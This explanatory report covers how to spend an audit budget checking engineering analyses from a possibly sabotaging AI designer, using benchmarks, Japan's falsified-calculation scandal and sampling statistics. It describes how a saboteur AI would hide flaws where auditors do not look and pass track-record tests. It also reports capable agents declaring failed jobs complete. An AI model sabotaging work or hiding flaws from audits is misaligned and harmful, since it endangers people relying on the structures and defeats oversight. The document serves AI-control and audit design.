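# Audit budgets and spot checks for engineering analyses produced by an untrusted AI designer

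## What is an audit budget for an AI designer's analyses?

An engineering analysis is a calculation or simulation, with its inputs, model and results, that supports a conclusion about safety, such as that a beam will carry its load or that a pressure vessel will withstand its internal pressure. A large structure or machine needs hundreds of these analyses, and someone other than the author usually checks at least part of the work before construction starts. The audit budget is the total expert time, computing and money available for that checking.

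AI has made analyses much easier to produce, but checking them carefully still takes expert time. An AI designer is a highly capable AI system that produces both a design and the analyses meant to show that the design is safe. Its users may be unable to rule out that some of those analyses are wrong, by mistake or on purpose. Calling the designer untrusted means that nobody has shown it to be free of deliberate sabotage, not that any sabotage has occurred. A trusted model is an AI model that its users have good reason to think will not sabotage the work it checks. It is usually weaker than the designer, so it cannot replace it. The users must therefore decide which analyses to check and how closely.

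### From requirements to a safety conclusion

Suppose a steel bracket holds a pump to a wall. The requirements list what the bracket must survive: normal running, start-up, an earthquake, and a technician standing on it. Each combination of forces, temperatures or other conditions is called a load case and needs its own analysis. If the list omits a load case, the bracket can be unsafe even if every later step is done correctly.

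The analyst next puts numbers on the loads. Suppose the pump pushes down with 6,000 newtons in normal running, half a metre from the wall. The geometry is a flat bar 20 millimetres thick and 100 millimetres deep. The material data give the stress at which this steel starts to deform permanently, 250 megapascals (MPa, or newtons per square millimetre). For the supports, the analyst assumes that the end of the bar at the wall neither moves nor turns. A textbook formula gives the highest stress in a shape this simple. The force times its distance from the wall is 3,000,000 newton-millimetres, and dividing that by one sixth of the thickness times the depth squared gives 90 MPa.

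Engineers compare that stress with what the material can take by means of the margin of safety:

margin of safety = allowable stress ÷ (applied stress × required safety factor) − 1

With a required safety factor of 1.5, the bracket's margin is 250 ÷ (90 × 1.5) − 1, or 0.85. A design with a margin below zero fails the requirement. Suppose the pump exerts twice its normal force at start-up, but the analyst used the normal load for the start-up case. The true stress is 180 MPa and the true margin is −0.07. The reported margin, which is the one in the designer's analysis, is still 0.85, and the arithmetic behind it is correct.

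Real parts rarely have textbook shapes, so engineers use the finite element method, which divides the body into a mesh of small elements. A solver then computes how the elements deform and, from that, the stresses. The mesh introduces its own error. In *MechFoundry*, Luo, Conte and colleagues (2026) compared their solver with conventional finite elements on 47 objects. The results typically differed by 4.6 to 6.6% in displacement, but by 16 to 19% in a measure that also includes how quickly displacement changes across the body, which is what stress depends on. One level of refinement roughly halved the larger figure. So a mesh that gives roughly the right displacement may still give inaccurate stresses.

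The failure criterion is the rule that turns computed stresses into a pass or a fail. A slender part can buckle, and a vibrating one can crack from fatigue, at stresses well below those that cause permanent deformation, which is the obvious failure to test for. An analysis that applies the wrong criterion can therefore report a large margin against one kind of failure and miss the one that will occur. The written conclusion comes last, and it can differ from the results it is supposed to summarise.

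Flaws can enter at any of these points, but some are harder to find than others. Luo and colleagues argue that one can check the computation itself, but that nothing like a programmer's compiler or test suite catches mistakes in the decisions before it (how people use the object, what holds it, what loads it, and what it is made of). Recent failures fit this argument. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an AI agent defined a load as a pressure where the task required a force. A solver will run on either. *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reads structural drawings and sets up the simulation from them. The system scored 0.815 out of 1 for locating the points where members meet, but only 0.600 for detecting the supports.

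Running the designer's own input file through a second solver tests little beyond the last steps of the analysis. Re-derivation tests more because it repeats the analysis from the requirements onward without using the designer's model or results. It also takes far more work, since somebody has to make all the early decisions again, and it can still miss errors. If both analyses use the same wrong strength from the same handbook, their results will match and both will be wrong, which is called a common-mode error.

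### What AI agents do in engineering analysis

The most detailed industrial trial comes from GKN Aerospace in Sweden, which makes jet engine components. In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) built a realistic test case from the company's routine work and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The turbine rear structure, a load-bearing frame at the back of the engine, needed a new strength evaluation because a neighbouring part had changed and the engine manufacturer's loads had changed as a result. The shape, mesh and method stayed the same.

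The new load data differed from the old in four ways. The file was in YAML instead of JSON, so an existing script would have needed a new reader. Points on the model were named right and left instead of port and starboard, which would have made the simulation fail later. The other two differences would not have stopped the analysis. The numbers were in imperial units instead of metric, and a separate instruction required a correction factor of 1.04 on all forces along one axis. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues mark both as silent errors. How much a missed 4% correction matters depends on the part. If stress rises in proportion to force, the bracket's margin of 0.85 would drop to a harmless 0.78, while a part with a margin of 0.03 would fall to about −0.01 and fail.

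Two of the company's engineers used the agent only for load preparation. One approved a seven-step plan, let the agent run it and inspected the output at the end. The other, who was new to such tools, asked for one step at a time and checked each result before going on. Their load files were identical. The agent then did the task ten times unattended, and in these runs it also built and solved the finite element model, over a mock connection to the company's computing server. A company expert checked the logs and results by hand and found that the agent had handled all four deviations correctly in all ten runs. When instructed to stop if the data did not match the documented practice, the agent also did so reliably.

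This is a good result, but it covers only one scenario and came after the team had adjusted the set-up and moved from smaller models to larger ones to eliminate earlier failures. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues also give a formula for the minimum pass rate that an unbroken run of passes supports. At 95% confidence, 29 passes in a row are needed to support a pass rate of at least 90%, and 299 to support 99%. Ten passes support about 74%. A language model that graded the same runs agreed with the expert every time, but there were no bad runs to find, so a grader that approved everything would have matched the expert equally well. The developers also noticed that they were more tempted to accept the agent's output once a second AI reviewer had approved it.

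*A Multi-AI-agent Framework Enabling End-to-end Finite Element Analysis* (2026) covers a broader set of problems. It introduced AbaqusAgent in May, a system of cooperating AI agents that turns a plain-language description into a simulation in Abaqus, a widely used commercial finite element program. Its developers report a high success rate on a variety of solid mechanics problems. They also list wrongly defined load cases and boundary conditions, such as supports, among the causes of false simulations.

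By November, Luo and colleagues had an agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, that could start from a phrase as short as "a park bench". It obtained a shape, worked out how people use the object and what loads result, chose the materials and solved the case. It analyzed 50 objects, each taking an average of 6.5 minutes and costing an average of US$1.30. It is less clear whether the agent set up the analyses correctly. Only language models graded the work, in two panels whose agreement was slight to fair, and both panels gave a high grade to the supports and loads for only 24 of the 50 objects.

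The fact that a simulation runs is weak evidence that it is the right simulation. Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *StructureClaw*, tracked structural analyses from request to report. With generic guidance, AI agents passed the check on the model file in 87.0% of runs, but the model matched the reference structure in only 25.0%, and the whole chain succeeded in 22.0%. Specialised engineering guidance and checks raised whole-chain success to 82.9%, and to 97.3% for the best AI model. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, found that general-purpose coding agents match or beat purpose-built simulation agents (96.4% against 88.2% on 110 fluid-flow cases, though only 5 of 15 for either kind on a harder multiphysics set). This does not contradict the *StructureClaw* result, because their largest gain came from making the agent read tutorials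 for the solver, which is also specialised guidance. They also criticise most benchmarks in the field for checking only whether the generated code runs.

Scores are lower on tests that more closely resemble an engineer's daily work. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues at Google, 2026) sets 85 professional tasks, each with dozens of project documents to reconcile. The best agent, again running on Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 50.6% overall and 46.6% on the ten structural tasks. These scores are not error rates for ordinary work, because the structural tasks were all made harder until a leading agent stopped doing well on them, and much of the score depends on whether a design is economical as well as safe. The share of delivered items that met every hard constraint, meaning those that concern safety and feasibility, is more useful to an auditor. On the tasks made harder this way, it was only 41.3%,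 although the items met 91% of their constraints on average.

Other recent benchmarks show the same gap between plausible and correct output. In *CAE-Bench* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks on 24 fixed problems but averaged 42.48 out of 100 when it had to write reusable solvers, mostly for fluid flow, that would work on inputs it had not seen. Most of the cases that scored zero ran without trouble and gave well-formed but inaccurate results. In *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), a set of mainly optical design tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs for all 16 open problems but met the performance targets on two.

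All these percentages will date quickly. On the Google tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored eight points above its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. The way strong agents fail may last longer. Gao and colleagues tested seven models on 26 engineering programs, where the best score was 44.7 out of 100, and looked at how the failed runs ended. Weaker models mostly ran out of turns, which leaves visibly unfinished work. The two strongest mostly declared the job complete, which is how 74% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's ended. An auditor of a capable designer should therefore expect the flawed analyses to look much like the sound ones.

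### Honest error and deliberate sabotage

These trials measure honest failure. Honest flaws come from the work itself, such as an ambiguous drawing or a badly documented data file. They can cluster. A designer that overlooked the 1.04 factor, for example, would have carried the error into every load case in the delivery. But honest flaws don't depend on who will check which analyses, so an auditor who examines forty analyses and finds them sound has learned something about the rest, as long as the forty are fairly typical.

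That inference fails if the designer is sabotaging its work. A designer that wants a flaw to survive can choose where to put it, and has good reason to pick an analysis that auditors tend to skip or a step that the quick checks don't reach. Clean results on the analyses that auditors usually pick are then weak evidence about the others. A good track record is weak evidence too. The formula behind the 29 and 299 passes assumes that each run is an independent trial with the same chance of failure, but a designer that fails on purpose can pass every trial and fail on the one job that matters. Human engineers have also exploited review habits, as falsified structural calculations in Japan showed.

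Random selection solves part of this problem. If the designer has to submit all its analyses before the auditors draw the sample, it cannot know which ones to keep free of flaws. It can still make a flaw hard to recognise in an analysis that the auditors check. AI control refers to safety measures meant to work even if the model is acting against its users.

### Four ways to spend the budget

In a hypothetical example, an AI designer has delivered 400 analyses of one structure. Re-deriving one analysis takes 20 expert hours. Screening one, which means running a quick check to decide whether it needs a closer look, takes the equivalent of half an expert hour, with computing converted into expert time. The users' audit budget is 800 expert hours.

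| Option | Analyses checked | Cost in expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | none | 0 |
| Screen everything | 400, lightly | 200 |
| Re-derive a random sample | 40, in full | 800 |
| Redo everything | 400, in full | 8,000 |

Accepting every analysis unchecked is reasonable only if the users already trust the designer, or if a failure would do little harm. Redoing every analysis gives the most protection, but it takes ten times the budget and gives up much of the saving that made an AI designer attractive. At the rate that Luo and colleagues recorded, 400 analyses would take about 43 hours of running time and cost about US$520. That rate is for park benches, which are much easier to analyze than the load cases of a certified structure.

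Screening covers every analysis, using trusted tools (such as a program that confirms that the support forces balance the loads) or a trusted model that reads the work. Its usefulness depends on its identification probability and its false alarm rate. The identification probability is the chance that a check recognises a flaw in an analysis it is applied to. For a half-hour check, that chance may be low for the early decisions where flaws are hardest to spot. The false alarm rate is the share of sound analyses that the check flags as suspect. Re-deriving an analysis takes 20 hours, so if screening flagged a tenth of 400 sound analyses, re-deriving them all would take the entire 800 hours.

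A spot check is a re-derivation of a randomly chosen analysis. Its identification probability should be much higher, but it can't find flaws in analyses that weren't chosen. Users ultimately care about the detection probability, the chance that the whole audit finds at least one flawed analysis if any exist. Suppose exactly one of the 400 analyses is flawed. Forty spot checks have a one in ten chance of including it, so the detection probability is at most 0.1, however good the experts are. The detection probability is higher when many analyses are flawed.

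The users can also direct re-derivations at the load cases where an error would do the most harm, and they can combine all of these approaches. Screening everything first takes 200 hours and leaves 600, enough for 30 re-derivations instead of 40, so it is worthwhile only if it is at least as useful as the ten re-derivations it replaces.

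## What does it cost to recheck every analysis?

Redoing all 400 analyses in the earlier example would take 8,000 expert hours. Japan has real figures for a similar kind of rechecking. In 2007, it went from lightly checking structural calculations to requiring a second review for larger buildings, after an architect had falsified calculations for years and both public and private inspectors had approved them.

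### How falsified calculations passed inspection

Hidetsugu Aneha ran a small office near Tokyo that calculated how much reinforcing steel condominiums and hotels needed to survive an earthquake. Before construction starts in Japan, a local authority or a private inspection company must confirm that the design meets the legal minimum, and larger buildings need a structural calculation to prove it. Aneha specified too little steel and altered the calculations to hide this. *構造計算書偽装問題に関する緊急調査委員会 報告書* (2006), from an inquiry for Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT), lists 98 falsified buildings by Aneha and eight by two other designers, going back to about 1998. Four cases of apparent error bring the total to 110. By the end of March 2006, officials had assessed 88 of these and found that 75 fell short of the legal minimum.

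The calculation for a building has much the same stages as the one for the pump bracket. A program works out the stress that the loads cause in each beam and column, then checks whether each cross-section can take it. In falsified designs that one private company had reviewed, the stresses used in the second stage were lower than those calculated in the first, so a building built to them would be too weak even if all the later arithmetic was correct. MLIT's inspectors reported in *指定確認検査機関等への立入検査の結果について* that the company missed this because nobody compared the two sets of stresses. Two employees had reviewed these designs, one for the building confirmation and one for a separate housing quality certificate, and neither caught the discrepancy.

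The comparison takes little work, but many reviewers skipped it. The inspectors visited 50 private companies in December 2005 and found that 24 had skipped it entirely for at least some designs. At 46 companies, no reviewer reported having considered, before the scandal, that someone might tamper with a program's results. The companies had on average only 1.4 inspectors of their own who worked mainly on structures. The calculation for a ten-storey building could run to 200 to 300 pages. An official at an inspection company said in The Japan Times Weekly's *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation* (2005) that checking all of it was impossible.

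The inquiry also blamed how people used software. The ministry certified calculation programs, and reviewers had come to treat a certified program's output as proof of compliance, seldom examining the model behind it. An AI designer's neat, correctly formatted files could encourage the same habit.

Private inspectors also had a financial incentive to be lenient. Architects could choose which company approved their plans, and a structural engineer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Architect Jolts Trust in Japan Quake Safety* that inspectors who handled documents to the client's advantage got more work. But 29 public authorities and six private companies missed falsified designs, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

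Reports differ on how the falsification came to light. The Los Angeles Times credits an internal audit at eHomes, a private inspection company that had repeatedly approved Aneha's designs. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Japanese buildings fraudulently designed* (2006), it began when a worried contractor asked another engineer to check one design. The Japan Times account starts later, when an inspection company told the ministry that it had failed to detect fabricated data. These may be steps in the same sequence of events, but none of the three reports connects them. In the first two accounts, someone rechecked Aneha's work outside the normal approval process.

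### What the recalculations found

To find out whether other designers' calculations were sound, the ministry then ordered checks of 103 buildings that private companies had approved and of 389 condominiums and other buildings across the country. The National Institute for Land and Infrastructure Management (NILIM), which advised the ministry, went through the documents and recalculations with academics and practising engineers. NILIM's *Compliance with building standards* reports that only about 1% of the buildings were not earthquake resistant. But about 24% of the 103 and 13% of the 389 were strong enough but had errors in their calculations. Most of these errors were mismatches between the model and the actual structure, on points the rules left to the designer.

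The detailed counts come from MLIT's *指定確認検査機関の確認物件から抽出したマンション等１０３件の調査について* (2007) and, for the 389, from MLIT's *既存分譲マンション等の耐震性のサンプル調査について* (2008). The last row of the table covers a later investigation of a single design office, reported in MLIT's *(有)藤建事務所が設計等に関与した物件の調査結果について* (2010).

| Buildings rechecked | Number | Falsified | Other errors | Not strong enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by private companies | 103 | 0 | 26 | 1 |
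| Existing condominiums and others | 389 | 2 | 55 | 5 |
| Designs involving one suspect office | 104 | 6 | 12 | 2 |

Two of the 389 were still unresolved at that count, and one of the five weak buildings was weak because of bad construction. Suspicion predicted falsification well, since about 6% of the suspect office's buildings had falsified designs, against 0.5% of the 389. But only one of that office's six falsified designs was too weak.

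These percentages don't apply to Japanese buildings in general, because the surveys deliberately took designs with relatively severe conditions. For the 103, inspectors started from recent approvals, preferring buildings of ten or more storeys, and drew about 50 per company at random. They then checked the drawings for slender members and light reinforcement, kept the ten or so with the least margin, and chose about two per company from those. A modelling error is more likely to push a building below the limit if the building had little margin already, so the 1% probably overstates the share of weak buildings overall. It is harder to say whether the selection raised or lowered the share with errors.

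A quick check was good at finding the weak buildings. A specialist association had marked 40 of the 389 as doubtful because the drawings and calculations disagreed or the modelling looked unnatural. By November 2007, according to MLIT's *既存分譲マンション等の耐震性のサンプル調査について* (2007), officials had cleared 14 of the 40 and were still working on five. The four buildings they had so far found too weak were all among the 40. Of the other 349, 33 had errors, none serious enough to matter. However, officials may have looked harder at the buildings already under suspicion, so these results may overstate how well the screening worked.

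It also seems to matter who does the recheck. MLIT's *耐震性の再確認を行ったマンションの件数及びその結果* covers 12,314 condominium buildings that property developers had rechecked voluntarily and reported on in March 2006. Developers or the original designers checked 7,993 of these and found no problems, while third parties checked 4,321 and found five. Most of these checks compared documents without recalculating anything. Four of the five problems came from the 421 buildings that third parties recalculated, while developers and designers recalculated 694 and found none. If the two groups had been equally likely to find a problem in each building they recalculated, the chance that third parties would find all four would be only about 2%. But nobody assigned the buildings at random, and developers may have sent the doubtful ones to third parties.

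### The second review and its price

The new law took effect on 20 June 2007. It added a review by structural experts at a separate body for reinforced concrete buildings over 20 metres high, steel buildings of four or more storeys and wooden buildings over 13 metres. Smaller buildings also needed the review if the designer used one of the more advanced calculation methods or a certified program. A member of parliament asked why the country needed a second layer when the existing inspectors could do their job properly. The government answered that finding every falsification required detailed examination and recalculation, and that the existing inspectors were too few and lacked the expertise. MLIT's *構造計算適合性判定制度に係る関連データ* reproduces the parliamentary record of this answer.

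If the designer used a certified program, the reviewers check how the data were entered, enter them again and rerun the calculation. Otherwise, they check the calculation for unsuitable inputs and abnormal results. In both cases they start from the designer's work, so the costs below are probably lower than the cost of redoing each calculation from the requirements.

MLIT's *構造計算適合性判定制度の現状* reports that 14,488 buildings went through the second review in fiscal 2009, 2.9% of all building approvals. Yokohama charged 157,300 yen to review a building of 2,000 to 10,000 square metres if the designer had used a certified program, and 255,000 yen if not. At the lower rate, fees for all 14,488 buildings would have totalled about 2.3 billion yen, or roughly US$25 million at the exchange rates of the time.

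If 1% of these designs were too weak, as in the surveys, and the review caught every one, the fees would come to about 16 million yen for each weak building found. The real figure must be higher, since the surveys picked designs with little spare strength and no review catches everything. It still looks cheap compared with the cost of demolishing a finished block of flats. The Los Angeles Times reported that 13 of the first 14 Aneha buildings that engineers re-examined received demolition orders.

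The delays were much more expensive. The legal time limit for approving a larger building rose from 21 days to 35, or up to 70 in some cases. Buildings that needed the second review waited an average of about 100 days in the worst month of 2008 and about 70 days in the second half of 2009, including the time applicants spent on revisions. Japan had started about 1.23 million homes in 2005. For 2007, The Japan Times expected fewer than 1.1 million, which would be the lowest total in 40 years. According to Tokyo Reporter's *Architect Aneha shaking construction industry*, housing starts fell 44% year on year in September 2007, 35% in October and 19% in December. The government cut its growth forecast from 2.1% to 1.3% and named the housing slump as one cause.

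MLIT's monthly approval figures suggest that most of the initial drop had causes other than rechecking. In July 2007, the first full month under the new law, approvals of all buildings were 39.4% lower than a year earlier, a drop of about 24,000. The second review passed only 2,286 buildings in its busiest month up to 2010, so even if approvals of such buildings had stopped completely, that would explain less than a tenth of the drop. Approvals of small buildings such as two-storey wooden houses also fell by 34.5%, although these buildings needed no structural calculation and kept their old seven-day limit. The market had already been shrinking before June, but much less sharply.

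These figures count a block of a hundred flats as one approval, but blocks of flats were hit hardest. In November, construction starts were down 63.9% for condominiums and 7.6% for ordinary houses. The review probably did matter for large buildings, and in the first months there was very little capacity to carry it out. Reviewers passed one building in July, 52 in August and 208 in September, and the monthly total did not exceed 2,000 until March 2008. Even in 2010, only 161 of about 2,300 registered reviewers did this work full time. Ibaraki Prefecture's *改正建築基準法の円滑施行のため各種対策を取り確認件数が改正前の水準に回復* describes how the prefecture appointed more review bodies and reviewers, cut handling time by about 30% and promoted a check of applications before submission. By January 2008, its approvals were back at the level before the reform.

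Much of the rest was paperwork and confusion. Inspectors had long let designers correct careless drawings during approval, but now anything beyond a minor slip meant a new application, as MLIT's *建築主の皆様へ* warned building owners. Some applicants thought they could correct only misspellings, and in October the ministry had to issue a leaflet saying otherwise. Sumi (2007), in *Revised Building Standard Law and the Present Conditions of the Correspondence*, saw no essential technical change in the law and blamed the confusion on a lack of publicity. The Japan Times held the ministry mainly responsible for not telling the industry about changes it had known of well in advance. A year after the reform, the structural engineers' association JSCA complained in *建築基準法等改正一年経過後の実情について* (2008) that some reviewers still asked excessive questions and made designers do unnecessary work.

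The ministry reduced some of this burden while keeping the review. In December 2007 it cut the number of examiners for simple designs from two to one. By April 2010 the second review itself took 18.2 days on average. In June 2010 the ministry allowed the ordinary approval and the second review to run at the same time, accepted more corrections, and cut about 90% of the items from a checklist that private companies had to file.

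An organisation that decides to recheck all of an AI designer's work could avoid most of Japan's start-up costs by training reviewers first and introducing the rules gradually. The shortage of qualified reviewers would be harder to avoid, because an AI designer can increase its output much faster than anyone can train them.

### What Japan kept, and what other countries do

The second review continued after the disruption ended. GFDRR's *Converting Disaster Experience into a Safer Built Environment*, a later World Bank case study, describes it as a standard step for larger buildings. Private companies still handle most first-line approvals (about 80% in 2016). The ministry also wrote clearer rules for modelling choices that designers had made themselves, so that fewer of those choices depended on one person's judgement.

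Alongside the review, Japan kept a smaller version of the original surveys, in which officials periodically redo a sample of structural calculations. NILIM says the purpose is to find points that designers easily misunderstand or lack information about. The ministry has since widened the range of buildings covered, and from 2017 it extended sampling to materials on the market, such as ready-mixed concrete and steel. Japan therefore reviews every calculation for its most demanding ordinary buildings and uses samples to learn what is going wrong more widely.

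The UK and Germany also have long-standing schemes. In the UK, the most complex or unusual highway structures need a Category 3 check, in which a separate organisation does its own analysis. This is closer to a re-derivation than the Japanese review is. In Germany, state-approved proof engineers check structural calculations before construction, for fees that rise with the building's value and difficulty. Like Japan, both countries exempt many simple structures from this level of checking.

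### Where the money goes in a recheck

Rechecking an analysis means building a second model, running it, and, if the two results differ, finding out why. AI reduces the cost of some of these steps more than others.

Japanese fees give a rough idea of how much money is saved when a reviewer can simply rerun a model. Yokohama charged 45% more for the smallest buildings and 83% more for the largest when the analysis did not use a certified program. In Osaka Prefecture's *構造計算適合性判定の手数料*, the difference is 32% at the bottom of the scale and 82% at the top. But a reviewer who starts from the designer's data can inherit the designer's mistakes. Building a fresh model avoids some of them, and AI has made this part of the work much cheaper. The agent that analyzed household objects built its models in minutes, though its choice of supports and loads was often doubtful. Someone still has to check those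 inputs, and the AI that builds the second model must be sufficiently independent of the designer.

Computing was already a small part of the cost for ordinary structures. AI can set up and monitor the runs, which saves some expert time, but it does not reduce the computing required for a large simulation.

Resolving differences is slow. The average second review in April 2010 took 18.2 days. Reviewers had the file for only 6.9 of those days and spent the other 11.3 waiting for applicants to answer their questions. These are calendar days, not hours of work, but they show where a project loses time. The survey of 389 buildings was also slow, with 87 cases still open in June 2007, a year and a half after the scandal became public.

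One dispute shows why such questions can take so long. UR, a public housing agency, had lost the calculations for two blocks of flats that it had sold. It redid them in 2003 and told residents that the structure was sound apart from a known problem with the foundations. Engineers from JSCA then rebuilt the calculations from the surviving drawings. According to UR都市機構's *機構の分譲住宅に係るＪＳＣＡの構造計算結果について* (2006), the weakest parts of one block had 100% of the required earthquake strength if a coefficient used to judge shear failure was 1.0, but only 83% at 1.1 or 71% at 1.2, the values the agency normally used. The agency accepted that its earlier recalculation had contained errors and poor engineering judgement. Recalculating could not settle which coefficient was appropriate. An AI could have traced the disagreement to that coefficient in minutes, but someone with the authority to choose a value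 would still have had to do so.

The effect on an audit budget depends on how often the two results disagree. In the earlier example, a re-derivation takes 20 hours. Suppose building the model takes 14 of those hours and running it takes one. Suppose also that a quarter of the analyses show a difference, about the share of the 103 Japanese buildings that had errors, and that each difference takes 20 hours to resolve. Resolving differences then adds an average of five hours per analysis, which brings the total to 20.

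If AI cuts the model-building time from 14 hours to two, the average re-derivation time falls to eight hours. The 800-hour budget then covers 100 re-derivations instead of 40, but redoing all 400 still takes 3,200 hours, four times the budget. Resolving differences now takes up more than 60% of the time. If the AI builds careless models and half of the analyses show a difference, the average rises to 13 hours and the total to 5,200, which cancels more than 40% of the time saved.

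## How many analyses must be re-derived at random?

The 800-hour budget in the earlier example covers only 40 to 100 re-derivations, so the users have to rely on a sample. The sample's value depends mainly on how many of the 400 analyses are flawed, which the users don't know.

### The chance of including a flawed analysis

Suppose the designer delivers N analyses, r of them flawed, and the auditors draw n at random. Write C(N, n) for the number of different sets of n analyses that they could draw from N. All these sets are equally likely. A set misses every flaw only if all its members come from the N − r sound analyses, and there are C(N − r, n) sets like that. So:

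chance of including at least one flawed analysis = 1 − C(N − r, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, a paper on checking election results, point out that the answer stays the same if n and r are swapped. This makes the calculation easier by hand, because one can go through the flaws one at a time. With 40 spot checks among 400 analyses, the sample misses the first flawed analysis with probability 360/400. If it does, it misses the second with probability 359/399, and so on. For five flaws the product is 0.59, so the sample includes at least one of them 41% of the time.

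The table gives the results for other numbers of flaws. The third column shows the results if re-derivation finds only 80% of the flaws in the analyses checked.

| Flawed analyses among 400 | 40 checks include one | 40 checks recognise one | Checks needed to include one with 95% probability | Expert hours for those checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 380 | 7,600 |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 311 | 6,220 |
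| 5 | 41% | 34% | 180 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 66% | 57% | 103 | 2,060 |
| 20 | 88% | 82% | 55 | 1,100 |

Forty spot checks will probably find a flaw if the delivery has many, but will probably find none if it has only one or two. With 100 checks, the chance of selecting at least one flawed analysis rises to 25% if the delivery contains one and 76% if it contains five.

Inspectors in many fields use the same formula. Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025) explain in *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive* that it underlies an international standard for inspecting isolated batches of goods. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies it to checking AI computations. If someone has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks of a computation, checking ten blocks at random reveals the tampering about 65% of the time.

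To find the sample size for a desired probability c, the usual approximation is:

n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/r))

At 95% the formula is never more than three checks too high. For five flaws it gives 181 instead of the exact 180. Aslam and colleagues recommend first subtracting (r − 1)/2 from N, which makes the formula almost exact, and they prove that it never gives too small a sample. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also uses an approximation. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, two of its statisticians, Krieger and Burr, found that the approximation overstates the sample size by at most three in any case relevant to the agency's work.

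A rougher rule for 95% is to check 3N/r items, so that the sample contains three flawed ones on average. The rule is close only when the sample is a small part of the whole. For 20 flaws it gives 60 checks instead of 55, but for five it gives 240 instead of 180. For a single flaw it gives 1,200, which is three times the total number of analyses.

### Shares, numbers and groups

A rule such as "check 10%" gives very uneven protection. If 1% of the analyses are flawed, a 10% sample includes a flawed one about a third of the time in a delivery of 400, but almost 99% of the time in a delivery of 4,000. The sample needed to detect a given rate of flaws hardly grows with the size of the delivery. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a standard for inspecting plant shipments, lists the sample sizes for detecting a 5% infestation with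 95% confidence as 55 units from a lot of 400 and 59 from a lot of 100,000.

For a structure, however, the number of flaws matters more than the share. Election auditors and nuclear inspectors can often calculate the smallest number of bad items that would do harm. In an example from Aslam and colleagues, a candidate wins by 1% in a county with 400 precincts. If nobody would dare to shift more than a fifth of the votes in any precinct, a cheat must have corrupted at least ten precincts to change the result, so 103 checks are enough for 95% confidence. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a power plant with 100 assemblies of low-enriched fuel. A thief would have to take 15 of them to get the quantity that the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb. Five random checks then meet the agency's 50% detection target for this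 material. (The target for plutonium and highly enriched uranium is 90%.)

An engineering audit has no such minimum, because one flawed analysis may be enough to make a structure collapse. The relevant row of the table is therefore the first, where random sampling performs worst.

The way auditors draw the sample also affects the work required and the chance of catching a flaw. Re-deriving ten load cases for one part takes less work than re-deriving one load case for each of ten parts, because one model serves all ten. Suppose the 400 analyses consist of ten load cases for each of 40 parts, and a wrong material strength has spoiled all ten analyses of one part. A sample of 40 analyses drawn individually has a 66% chance of including at least one bad analysis. Drawing four parts and re-deriving all ten analyses of each has only a 10% chance of including the bad part. Drawing one analysis from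 each part always includes a bad one. The IPPC standard recommends considering this last approach, called stratified sampling, when flaws are likely to cluster, as honest flaws often do. Stratified sampling is no better than drawing analyses individually at catching a single flawed load case.

### When a re-derivation can miss the flaw

The probability of detecting a single flaw is the share of analyses checked times the identification probability, which is the chance that checking the flawed analysis reveals the flaw. If the identification probability is 0.8, checking 40 of the 400 analyses at random detects the flaw 8% of the time. Checking all 400 detects it 80% of the time, so no sample size can reach 95%.

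When more analyses are flawed, a larger sample can compensate for checks that miss flaws. The IPPC standard, which also uses an 80% detection rate as an example, counts only the bad units that inspectors would find if they looked at everything. Twenty flawed analyses then count as 16, and the sample needed for 95% confidence of finding at least one rises from 55 to 68.

Halving the identification probability lowers the chance of catching a single flaw as much as halving the number of checks does. Eighty 10-hour checks with an identification probability of 40% are exactly as likely to catch the flaw as forty 20-hour checks with a probability of 80%. Auditors should therefore shorten a re-derivation only if its identification probability falls by a smaller proportion than the time it takes.

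The third column of the table assumes that each miss is independent of the others. If all 20 flawed analyses contain the same subtle flaw, an expert who overlooks it once will probably overlook it again. In the extreme case, where experts recognise either every instance of the flaw or none, the detection probability for 20 flawed analyses is 71% instead of 82%.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditors re-derive 40 of the 400 analyses, chosen at random, recognise every flaw they meet, and find none. If 28 of the 400 had been flawed, the sample would have missed all of them less than 5% of the time. The auditors can therefore rule out 28 or more flawed analyses (7% of the delivery) with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out 27. If they had only a 0.8 probability of recognising each flaw, they could rule out only about 35 or more.

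A clean sample is almost no evidence against a single fatal flaw, because the sample would be clean 90% of the time even if the flaw existed. The IPPC standard likewise states that sampling can never prove that a shipment is free of pests. It also forbids inspectors to repeat a correctly drawn sample in the hope of getting a different result.

The acceptable limit depends heavily on the use. In AI research, for example, *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns existing mathematics problems into programs that generate new versions with answers. Experts checked 209 of the new versions and found no errors, which puts the error rate below 1.4% with 95% confidence. Versions from the same program can share a mistake, so Cheng and colleagues also counted each of the 149 families of problems only once, which raises the limit to 2.0%. They conclude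 that people can use further problems of this kind without reviewing them.

That is reasonable for a mathematics test, where a few wrong answers barely change the scores, but a rate of 1.4% would allow five flawed analyses in an engineering delivery of 400. The adjustment for families matters in engineering too, because forty spot checks that cover only ten independently built models may reveal little more about modelling errors than ten checks would.

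### How far a pass should raise trust

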